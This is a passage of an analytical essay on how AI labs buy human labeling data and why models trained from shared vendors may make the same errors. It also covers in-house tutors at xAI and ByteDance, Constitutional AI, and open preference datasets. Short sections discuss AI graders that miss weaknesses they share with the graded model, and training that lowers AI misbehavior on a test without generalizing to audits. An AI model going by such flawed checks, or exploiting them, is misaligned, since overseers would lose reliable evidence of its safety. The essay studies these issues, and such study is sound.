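Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied a more general version of this question in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that automated systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people, as when every employer's screening software rejects the same job applicants. To measure this, they divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance would produce.

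In one test, the researchers trained three models on US census data to predict whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line, and whether the person had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people or from separate random samples of the same population. Models that shared people generally made errors on the same individuals more often, even when sharing made no difference to accuracy. This held in most cases across the three datasets and four types of model they tried, and the gap closed as the samples grew.

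Sharing a vendor that doesn't reuse data is more like the condition with separate samples, because each lab gets different labels from one pool of annotators. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test samples from different populations, which would correspond to different vendors, so their result is better evidence about reuse than about shared annotators. But the closing gap suggests that with enough data, it hardly matters whether two models learn from the same examples or different ones from the same pool. If so, a ban on reuse would do little to keep the models of two labs that share a vendor from becoming alike.

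In a second set of tests, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on CLIP, a large image model, failed on the same faces less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. A vendor with a large and varied pool of accountants might likewise do less to make models alike than a small one whose twenty accountants all trained at the same firm.

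### How alike current models are

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 prompts that have no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers to the same prompt from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some models even used the same phrases. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese lab, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe phone cases.

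Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, since any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and some vocabulary. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what different ideas would produce. This does not explain all the high scores, since only 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it shows more about how models repeat themselves than about how they resemble each other.

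The metaphors themselves are clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, though, and neither study measured how often they make it now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people, and found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

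Kim and colleagues studied wrong answers, which are easier to compare. They compared every pair of 71 models on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, counting only the questions both models got wrong. On average, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

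Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A careless law student would probably choose many of the same wrong answers as the models. Faulty questions could also explain part of the agreement. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong in the same way.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond chance. Their measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement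 and takes account of how much probability each model gave to each option. The questions' difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough check on how much a shared vendor could matter. After accounting for accuracy, they found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points among the 71 models and 6.6 points among the 349. Accuracy had a larger effect than company among the 71, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Models from one company usually share researchers, guidelines and much of their data as well as vendors, so one might expect a shared vendor alone to add less agreement than a shared company does.

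This check could mislead in two ways. If rival companies already share annotators, comparing models within and between companies would hide the annotators' effect. Exam questions also have correct answers, so annotators' tastes probably affect a model's exam answers less than its advice or refusals.

### What else could make models alike

The labs all train their models on much of the same web text. If most property websites explain the two-years-in-five rule but not when a seller stops meeting it, several models may omit Anna's deadline even if no annotator judged an answer about it. Common web text probably explains much of the agreement on exam questions, but it can't easily explain habits that appear only after post-training, such as the frequent use of "nuanced" that Juzek and Ward found in one version of Llama but not in the other.

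Labs also learn from each other's models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Kimi among the AI models that labeled some of its preference comparisons. These models followed almost the same guidelines as the human annotators. A lab that trains on such labels gets a mixture of its rivals' judgments without sharing a vendor with any of them. Chatbots have also written a good deal of the recent web, so a lab can pick up a rival's style by accident. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines and contamination from model-written text may have caused the resemblance they found, but say the exact causes are unclear.

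People in general may also like text that feels familiar. If 55% of annotators everywhere prefer the river metaphor to a more unusual one, every lab's model may end up writing about rivers, whichever vendor it uses. The models do seem able to write other metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues' most effective prompts, such as one that asked the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors that could be clearly classified.

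Similar guidelines are another possible cause. Chalkidis argues that the labs haven't moved beyond the goals researchers outlined in 2021. Two labs that reward the same qualities should get models with similar refusals and tone, even if they share no annotators. But guidelines are unlikely to mention metaphors for time, so they don't explain the river metaphors.

Finally, a vendor can make its customers' models alike through the AI it uses. Vendors use leading models to generate data and judge other models' attempts. According to Dagher, Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text, than on its employees. That comparison presumably excludes contractors, so Mercor may still spend far more on people than on AI. Some annotators also secretly use chatbots. If two vendors rely on the same model, labs that choose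 different vendors will still get data that reflects that model's preferences.

AI graders may also make expert data more like crowd data. Jha had three open-weight models judge the pairs of answers that the crowd workers and experts had labeled. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A vendor that uses a similar model to check its accountants' work could therefore shift that work toward what a crowd would say.

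These explanations predict resemblance in different places:

| Cause | Where models should be most alike |
|---|---|
| A vendor's annotators | Among that vendor's customers, and only after post-training |
| Common web text | Everywhere, including before post-training |
| Other models' outputs | Between a lab's model and the rival model it learned from, including favorite phrases |
| A general liking for familiar text | Among all labs that use human preferences, whoever their vendors are |
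| Similar guidelines | In refusals, tone and anything else the rules cover |
| Vendors' use of AI | Among customers of all vendors that use the same model |

Goel and colleagues found that the trend is stronger after instruction tuning, which suggests that web text isn't the whole explanation, but the finding fits the other five explanations about equally well. The possible causes don't exclude each other, so more than one probably contributes.

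### How to isolate the vendor

No public study appears to separate a vendor's effect from the other causes. The main obstacle is that labs don't publish which vendor labeled which data. Jha wondered whether the three AI judges sided with the crowd because crowd workers had labeled their training data, but had no way to check. Public datasets often don't help either. Jha had to reject two others, one because no two people had rated the same item and the other because it left out who the annotators were.

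A researcher with a moderate budget could run the experiment without any lab's cooperation. It would require one base model (a model with no post-training), 10,000 prompts with two answers each, two vendors, and two sets of guidelines that differ about as much as two labs' guidelines do. Each vendor would label all the pairs of answers twice, once under each set of guidelines, with different annotators each time. The researcher would train a copy of the base model on each of the four sets of labels, then test the copies on 1,000 new prompts about which reasonable people disagree. The base model's web text and the answers used in training would be the same for every copy, so they could not explain why some pairs of copies are more alike than others.

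The researcher would also buy a fifth set of labels that repeats one combination of vendor and guidelines with new annotators, to find out how much two copies differ by chance. The results might look like this, though these numbers are made up:

| What two copies have in common | Prompts on which they take the same position |
|---|---|
| Vendor and guidelines | 90% |
| Guidelines only | 86% |
| Vendor only | 72% |
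| Neither | 70% |

Competing labs have different guidelines, so the most relevant comparison is between the last two rows. In those rows, sharing a vendor makes the models agree 2 percentage points more often. A study that used only one set of guidelines would find a 4-point difference and overstate the effect of sharing a vendor between competing labs.

If each comparison takes five minutes and annotators earn $50 an hour, a set of 10,000 comparisons costs about $42,000 in pay. Five sets would cost about $210,000 in pay, or a little over $300,000 in total if the vendors keep a third of the price. An AI lab could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for a university.

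The researcher would also have to find out whether any vendor effect came from the annotators themselves or from chatbots they used, perhaps by having some annotators work under supervision without AI. Two vendors might not be typical, so the experiment would be more convincing with four or five. Labs are buying more rubrics, and repeating the experiment with rubrics might show a larger effect, since a rubric can depend on one expert's judgment.

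### Why it matters if models miss the same cases

It does little harm if every chatbot compares time to a river, but similarity is more dangerous when people rely on several models to catch each other's mistakes.

Suppose a bank uses three models from three labs to screen messages for fraud, and a message gets through only if all three miss it. Each model misses 10% of fraudulent messages. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of fraudulent messages get through.

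Now suppose all three labs bought their examples of fraud from one vendor, whose annotators never thought of a fraudster posing as the victim's grandchild. Such messages make up 5% of all fraud, and every model misses them. Each model also misses another 5% independently of the others, but all three miss only about one message in 10,000 that way. In total, about 501 of every 10,000 fraudulent messages get through, fifty times as many as before. Each model still catches 90% of fraud, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

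The table shows how often every model misses a case if each misses 10% on its own:

| Share of each model's misses that come from a shared blind spot | Two models | Three models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even a small overlap in what the models miss removes most of the benefit of using several. If a shared vendor caused only a tenth of each model's misses, three models together would still miss about eleven times as much fraud as they would if their misses were independent.

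Real models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so on some of the 51 items the models may have shared a defensible reading. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model.

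Comparing models two at a time can hide how often they all fail together. Suppose each of three models misses 10 of 100 fraudulent messages, and any two models have 5 misses in common. If every pair shares the same 5, those messages get past all three models, but if each pair shares a different 5, none do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that real models all fail together more often than pairwise figures suggest. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a few of them may have been faulty.

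Buying models from different labs helps less than one might hope. The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At 10% error rates, pairing models from different families would therefore reduce the chance of a shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the study's data, both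 models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, mixing families gave slightly worse results. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different family.

Models that grade other models also tend to favor those that make similar mistakes. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. A lab that uses one model to grade another's safety tests could miss a weakness because the grader shares it.

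The remedy for a shared blind spot depends on its cause. If it came from a vendor's annotators, a lab could buy some of its fraud examples elsewhere. If the models learned it from the web, a new vendor would help only if its annotators recognized the frauds the models miss. The bank can't choose the labs' vendors, but it can measure the overlap by running all three models on frauds it already knows about and counting how many they all miss. That count will be too low if the same models have been screening the bank's messages, because some of the frauds that got past all three may never have been discovered.

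## Moving labeling in-house

A lab that worries about leaks or shared blind spots has several options between leaving all its labeling to vendors and employing every annotator itself. The table lists them, starting with those that change how the lab works the least.

| Measure | What it prevents or limits | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Code names | Annotators and job advertisements revealing the customer | Everything the vendor's managers know |
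| Orders split among vendors | Any one vendor seeing the whole plan | Each vendor's part of it |
| Separate vendor teams for each customer | Managers and annotators carrying details from one lab's project to another's | Reuse that the vendor's management approves, hacks, departing staff |
| Exclusive contracts | Resale of the same files | Variants, remembered methods, hacks, departing staff |
| Direct contracting | A vendor reselling the work, or a rival buying the vendor | What contractors learn, if they also work for rivals |
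| Owning the vendor | A rival buying it, or resale against the owner's wishes | Hacks, departing staff |
| Employed annotators | Annotators working for two labs at once | Departing employees, hacks of the lab itself, the lab's own job advertisements |

Splitting work among vendors makes a lab less likely to lose everything but more likely to lose something. Suppose hackers have a 10% chance of getting into any given vendor in a year. A lab with one vendor then has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it divides its work equally among four vendors, hackers have only a 0.01% chance of getting all of it, but a 34% chance of getting at least a quarter. The average loss is the same. This assumes that hackers attack each vendor separately, but the malicious LiteLLM updates that let attackers into Mercor affected thousands of organizations at once. In Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling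 Startup Explosion*, researchers said that Anthropic had tried lots of different startups.

A vendor can give each lab a separate team so that no project manager reads two labs' guidelines. But a small vendor may have only one manager who understands tax work, and a lab can't easily check whether two teams talk to each other.

Direct contracting removes the vendor's manager. For a 2022 project, Anthropic recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and later through Upwork. These marketplaces find the workers but don't design the project, so they learn much less about it than Surge or Mercor would.

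Owning a vendor doesn't necessarily end a lab's need for others. Meta was still giving work to Mercor nine months after it bought 49% of Scale AI.

### xAI's tutors

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is the best-documented American lab that employs its own annotators. It calls them tutors, and in September 2025 they made up most of its workforce. Some were generalists who moved between projects, from reviewing video to shaping Grok's personality. Others specialized in one subject.

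On the evening of Friday, September 12, xAI told the team by email that it was cutting back its general tutors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). At least 500 people lost their jobs. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that the team's manager and several other senior people had lost access to Slack a few days before the layoffs. Tutors then had less than 24 hours to take tests that would determine their future roles. On Monday the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining tutors that the cuts were over and that they would get 10% raises. A few hours later xAI let more than a hundred others go. Slack membership fell from over 1,500 to around 900 in less than a week.

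xAI was changing the kind of annotator it wanted. It said it would expand its specialist team tenfold, and it advertised jobs at $45 to $100 an hour, up from $35 to $65. From the start of 2026 it recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. By June it had paused this hiring too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Days later an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, replaced Pasini. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that the team still included hundreds of experts.

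Employing tutors directly gave xAI mixed protection against leaks. For *Inside Grok's war on woke* (February 2025), Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw the document that teaches new tutors how to rate answers. Rivals could therefore read about some of xAI's guidelines in the press, though no vendor had leaked them. The layoffs then put more than 600 people on the job market within a few days. They knew how xAI trained Grok and presumably still had a duty to keep its secrets, but other labs and vendors were free to hire them.

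xAI also never did all of this work itself. It bought data from Scale AI until around the time of Meta's investment. Many of the tutors who lost their jobs in the second round seem to have worked abroad on contracts with outside agencies. Those agencies would have known whom xAI was hiring, and perhaps what for.

### Platforms that labs own

*Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025) finds that many US companies outsource annotation, while Chinese companies generally keep it in-house or send it to labeling bases in smaller inland cities. Local governments and private companies often run these bases together. A lab that uses a jointly run base shares its instructions with a local government as well as a contractor.

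ByteDance and Alibaba have each built a platform that recruits experts directly. ByteDance launched Xpert in 2025 and says it has recruited more than 50,000 people, including writers and therapists. Alibaba launched Siriser in January 2026 and recruits teachers, mechanical engineers and composers, among others. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws largely on reporting by Rest of World, says that tasks on such platforms can take several hours and generally pay 100 to 500 yuan, or about $15 to $75.

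These platforms let a lab recruit as widely as a vendor could, without using one. No outside company learns what ByteDance is ordering or can resell it. But the experts aren't employees, and many have other jobs. Siriser's terms call them commercial collaborators, so Alibaba owes them no social insurance. An expert who works through both platforms could compare the two companies' tasks, much as an American annotator who works for two vendors can.

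Siriser's terms also let Alibaba and its partners sell what contributors submit, without asking or paying them again. Alibaba could therefore become a vendor to its own rivals. It would at least choose which of its own data to sell, whereas a lab that uses an outside vendor may never learn that its data was resold.

Nathan Lambert found China's data vendors to be of relatively poor quality, so secrecy may not be the main reason Chinese labs do this work themselves. In the same account, which bayesiansapien quotes, he says that researchers spend "meaningful time" making environments themselves. Their time is expensive, which suggests that the labs saw few good alternatives.

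### What other labs disclose about annotators

Far less is public about how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta divide labeling between their own staff and vendors. OpenAI runs its own data platform but leaves recruiting and pay to outside suppliers. Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations*, a piece of investment research, describes Anthropic as building internal control over its data operations. For both companies, moving labeling in-house may mean taking over the design and checking of the work while vendors still recruit the labelers.

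The labs' own documents say little about this. The table shows what Chalkidis found about annotators in documents published up to August 2025.

| Lab | Early models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Number of contractors, screening, demographics and full guidelines (InstructGPT) | Nothing further from GPT-4 onward |
| Anthropic | Recruitment, demographics and excerpts from the guidelines (2022 project) | "Several data work platforms" engage and manage the workers (Claude 3, similar for Claude 4) |
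| Google | Some projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity (Gemini 1) | Nothing further |
| Meta | Tests of writing, comprehension and agreement with guidelines on sensitive topics (Llama 2) | Vendors supply human-made data, which Meta combines with model-generated data (Llama 4) |
| Alibaba | Annotators rank answers; nothing on who they are (Qwen 2) | Nothing on who they are |

Anthropic is also the only one of these labs to have published preference comparisons from the work behind its chatbot, about 160,000 of them. Chalkidis suggests that the labs may disclose less now because they want to protect a competitive advantage, have little new to report about human feedback, or depend more on model-generated data. Meta said that most of Llama 3's training data was model-generated. Documents for some of the latest models in the survey don't mention whether the labs used human labels.

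### Why labs still use vendors

Employing annotators saves a lab money only if it can keep them busy. Suppose an accountant earns $60 an hour. A vendor that pays its workers two-thirds of what it charges, as Mercor does, would charge the lab $90 an hour. An employed accountant costs $2,400 for a 40-hour week, however much work there is. The same money buys about 27 hours from the vendor, so hiring is cheaper only if the lab has more than that much tax work every week. The real threshold is higher because the lab also has to pay for benefits, recruiting and quality control.

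The volume of work is a smaller obstacle than the range of expertise required. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which 500 employees could produce in six weeks at five minutes each. But the same employees couldn't switch from labeling tax questions to labeling cardiology questions a week later.

Sacra's analysis predicts that labs will take over the easiest work first, and that vendors will keep scarce experts, unusually hard tasks and independent checks. xAI did roughly the opposite in 2025, when it cut generalists and hired specialists. That makes sense as protection against leaks, since specialist tasks reveal more about a lab's plans, but specialists are also the workers a lab is least likely to need all year. Bloomberg describes the 2026 hiring pause as a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology, and contrasts xAI's approach with rivals' reliance on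 outside contractors. The pause is consistent with a return to vendors, a plan to use less human data, or a tight budget.

ByteDance has more clearly moved from in-house labeling toward buying data, as Z Finance reported. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* describes a new department that sets standards and buys, generates, cleans, and checks data for all of ByteDance's models. This is consistent with the move toward buying, because the department centralizes decisions about data whether or not ByteDance's own people label it. ByteDance also has a particular need for good data. Its founder told staff in July that it would "firmly reject distillation", and if it doesn't train on rivals' outputs, it has to get more data from people or from its own models.

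### Written principles instead of bought labels

AI feedback based on written principles also lets a lab order fewer comparisons, so vendors learn less.

Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Suppose one principle is to respect a user's right to make her own decisions, and the model has told Anna to get her parents' blessing before selling her condo. The lab asks the model to criticize its answer against the principle and rewrite it, then trains the model on the rewritten answer. Next, a model uses the principles to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, and its picks train a reward model, much as a human annotator's would. In the original version, AI feedback replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

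Anthropic publishes its principles, which it calls a constitution. This lets rivals read them, but it also lets outsiders see and criticize the values Anthropic is aiming for. Early versions drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. The constitution doesn't show how a model will interpret a principle in a particular case, whereas guidelines for annotators often include worked examples that settle this.

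More recent work tries to teach a model the reasons behind its rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits.

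This last result should worry a lab that buys safety data closely resembling its own tests. Explanations and stories seem to generalize further. A small internal team could probably produce them with a model's help and without telling a vendor anything.

Written principles may not carry over to enough situations. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found only that some kinds of training carry over better than others. A lab that relies on written principles therefore still has to look for situations where they don't shape the model's behavior, and people from many professions are likely to think of more such situations than its own staff.

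### What a lab might gain in alignment

One safety argument for in-house labeling is that it would improve communication. An annotator who finds a rule confusing can ask the researcher who wrote it, and the researcher can see mistakes before they affect thousands of labels. InstructGPT's contractors could ask researchers questions in a shared chat room, but the model still hedged too much, probably because the guidelines favored answers that admitted uncertainty. Close contact helps annotators apply a rule consistently, but consistency doesn't help if the rule is bad. Labs can also get this contact without employing annotators directly, as long as their vendor lets researchers and annotators talk.

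Controlling who labels the data matters less than a lab might expect, at least for the traits that researchers have measured. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, whether men or women rated the answers mattered less than how the researchers combined conflicting ratings, which a lab can decide even if it outsources all the labeling. Control matters more for expert work, because a lab that interviews its own accountants can be fairly sure that they know tax law and aren't secretly relying on a chatbot, as one of Mercor's experts did.

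The case for keeping safety data in-house is stronger. A file of prompts that get a model to help with fraud is useful to criminals as well as to rivals, and every vendor that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Safety datasets are also fairly small, so a lab could employ enough people to write them. The lab should still buy some of its safety tests from outsiders, because its own red team may miss the same attacks when writing tests that it missed when writing training data.

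In-house labeling could also reduce the mistakes that competing models share, but probably not by much. A shared vendor seems to be only one of several causes, and two labs' in-house labelers may have learned their habits at the same vendors. If a lab uses AI feedback instead, with its older model grading its new one, the new model may inherit the older one's blind spots. Those may differ from the blind spots of rivals' models, which helps a bank that checks messages with several labs' models, but the lab itself will find them harder to notice.

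### What might go wrong

The most serious objection is that a few like-minded people would decide a model's values. These decisions can be very specific. In a training document, xAI told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and gave examples of good and bad answers from Grok. When asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok had said yes but added a paragraph about systemic racism. xAI rated this a violation, saying the answer should have remained "a hard yes". It also faulted an answer about the US government's handling of the border for leaving out the government's critics. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favor right-wing beliefs.

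xAI could have sent the same document to a vendor, whose annotators would mostly have followed it. Employment made it easier to choose people who agreed. One worker thought the training process was designed to filter out tutors with left-leaning beliefs. One of the September 2025 tests, "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", asked for tutors' favorite memes on X, the social network owned by xAI, and a screenshot of their activity there. People who do well on such a test are likely to be heavy users of X, who differ from the public in many ways. xAI also planned a small group of specialists in politics, the subject on which a small group is hardest to justify.

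In August 2026, Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he called them the AI's "parents". SpaceX employees could teach Grok a lot about rockets, but they don't represent humanity well if Grok is also supposed to pick up their values.

xAI may not be typical. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that it seemed to be the biggest AI company actively trying to take a political stance. But the other labs' values also come from few people, even though they outsource. Chalkidis found that development teams most likely chose the goals for all six model families, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 concedes that its way of finding outside researchers probably favored the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. Santurkar, Durmus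 and colleagues' research found that post-trained models tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, a profile that Chalkidis compares to that of the tech industry's owners and skilled staff. The contractors who trained InstructGPT were mostly in Southeast Asia. Hiring annotators far from the lab doesn't by itself spread the power to choose values if the lab writes the guidelines and drops people who disagree with them.

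A lab can also ask the public for its views while keeping the training in-house. Chalkidis cites an experiment, conducted with Anthropic, that compared Anthropic's constitution with one based on the views of about 1,000 American adults. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias on many measures and was more willing to engage with contentious questions. A thousand Americans don't represent the world, but they are a broader group than a development team.

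Employees may also feel pressure to give the answers their employer wants. The September tests, followed the same day by layoffs, would have made any tutor cautious about disagreeing. But another xAI worker considered the political projects "very normal work", and Ars Technica's *xAI workers balked over training request to help "give Grok a face"* reports that some employees refused to take part in a project they found invasive. Contractors have at least as much to lose. A vendor can stop sending them work without giving a reason, and Siriser can reject a task and refuse to pay for it. Xpert's terms give ByteDance similar power. An employee with a contract may find it easier to object, though xAI's American tutors were promised pay only until November 30 or the end of their contracts, whichever came first.

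In-house work could also make it harder for outsiders to find out how labs train their models. Much of what the public knows about recent guidelines comes from careless vendors and annoyed contractors. If labs did all the labeling themselves, journalists would have fewer people to ask, although xAI's employees did talk. Still, leaks are a poor reason to outsource, because a leaked document gives a partial and often outdated picture. Labs could give a better one by publishing their guidelines and describing their annotators, as OpenAI did in 2022. Outsourcing hasn't made labs open either, since they became more secretive while vendors were doing much of the work.

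Losing the vendors' expertise is a practical problem that also affects safety. In September 2025 xAI listed 16 kinds of jobs for its specialist team, while Mercor and Handshake can each search millions of people. ByteDance has 50,000 experts, which suggests that a very large consumer company can build a comparable network, but a smaller lab probably can't. The smaller lab's accountants might all know that Anna has to sell by August 2027 but not know what a good adviser would tell someone selling a flat in São Paulo. If nobody on the staff knows, the lab may not realize that its model is giving bad advice.

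## Pooling labels between labs

Labs could also share labels with their rivals instead of guarding them. A small lab that knows nobody in São Paulo could then use another lab's Brazilian tax questions. There are three main ways to do this:

- **Open datasets.** Someone pays for labels and publishes them for anyone to train on.
- **A closed consortium.** Several labs contribute labels to a collection that only members can use.
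- **Shared rules or public input.** Labs work from the same principles, or the same survey of what the public wants, but each does its own labeling.

If lab A publishes Anna's question and its rubric, no vendor can leak them, but A loses any advantage they gave it and can no longer use the question as a fair test. In a consortium, outsiders can't see A's contributions, but the other members can see what A has been working on. Shared rules reveal the least, but each lab's prompts, experts and deadlines remain private, so a vendor can still leak them.

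### Open datasets and environments

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to widen the range of people who give feedback. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers without any guidelines on what a good answer was. Nearly all of them thought it important that a model be factual, but they disagreed widely about whether it should reflect their own values. Everyone spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. Participants were paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, which came to only about £16,000 in total. *PRISM-X* (2026) still uses the data to study personalized models because few other datasets link people's ratings to detailed profiles.

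Meta's Community Alignment is much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so a lab can see where they disagreed. Meta hired the annotators through a data labeling platform, so an open dataset can carry one platform's habits to everyone who trains on it.

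Zhang and colleagues also found that models' answers vary too little to match many people's preferences, a problem that recruiting more people doesn't solve. They showed 15,000 people in the same five countries everyday prompts with answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers fell in a narrow range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

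This matters because annotators usually choose among answers that models wrote. Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" may want an answer that draws on religious faith, or a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a devout annotator in Brazil and an atheist in France may pick the same one, and they will appear to agree from their labels.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train models toward particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers did little better than the originals, even when the answers came from PRISM's 21 models. Those trained on the more varied sets beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results,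 so the experiment shows that which answers are in a set matters, but it doesn't measure how much real users would like the new models.

People also share RL environments openly. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogs dozens, including one with financial questions about companies' annual reports and a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks. Prime Intellect, a startup, runs a hub where anyone can publish environments. Prime Intellect's staff say in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that they want to give other companies the training tools that only the big labs have now. Many of the free environments are games, puzzles or programming tasks, which a computer can grade cheaply. An environment that simulates a law firm, with a hundred documents written by lawyers, is harder to give away.

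### Public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows how labs could share rules without sharing labels. The experiment compared Anthropic's constitution with one from the American public. Researchers invited 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, and the participants cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each rule by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. The cutoff was about 0.72. Suppose two-thirds of participants are in group A and one-third in group B, and a rule has the support of 95% of A and 60% of B. About 83% of all participants support the rule, but it would be left out because its score is only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

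*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large enough to form its own opinion group but does little for a smaller one. If 5% of each group strongly objects to a rule and everyone else agrees, the rule scores 0.90 and easily passes.

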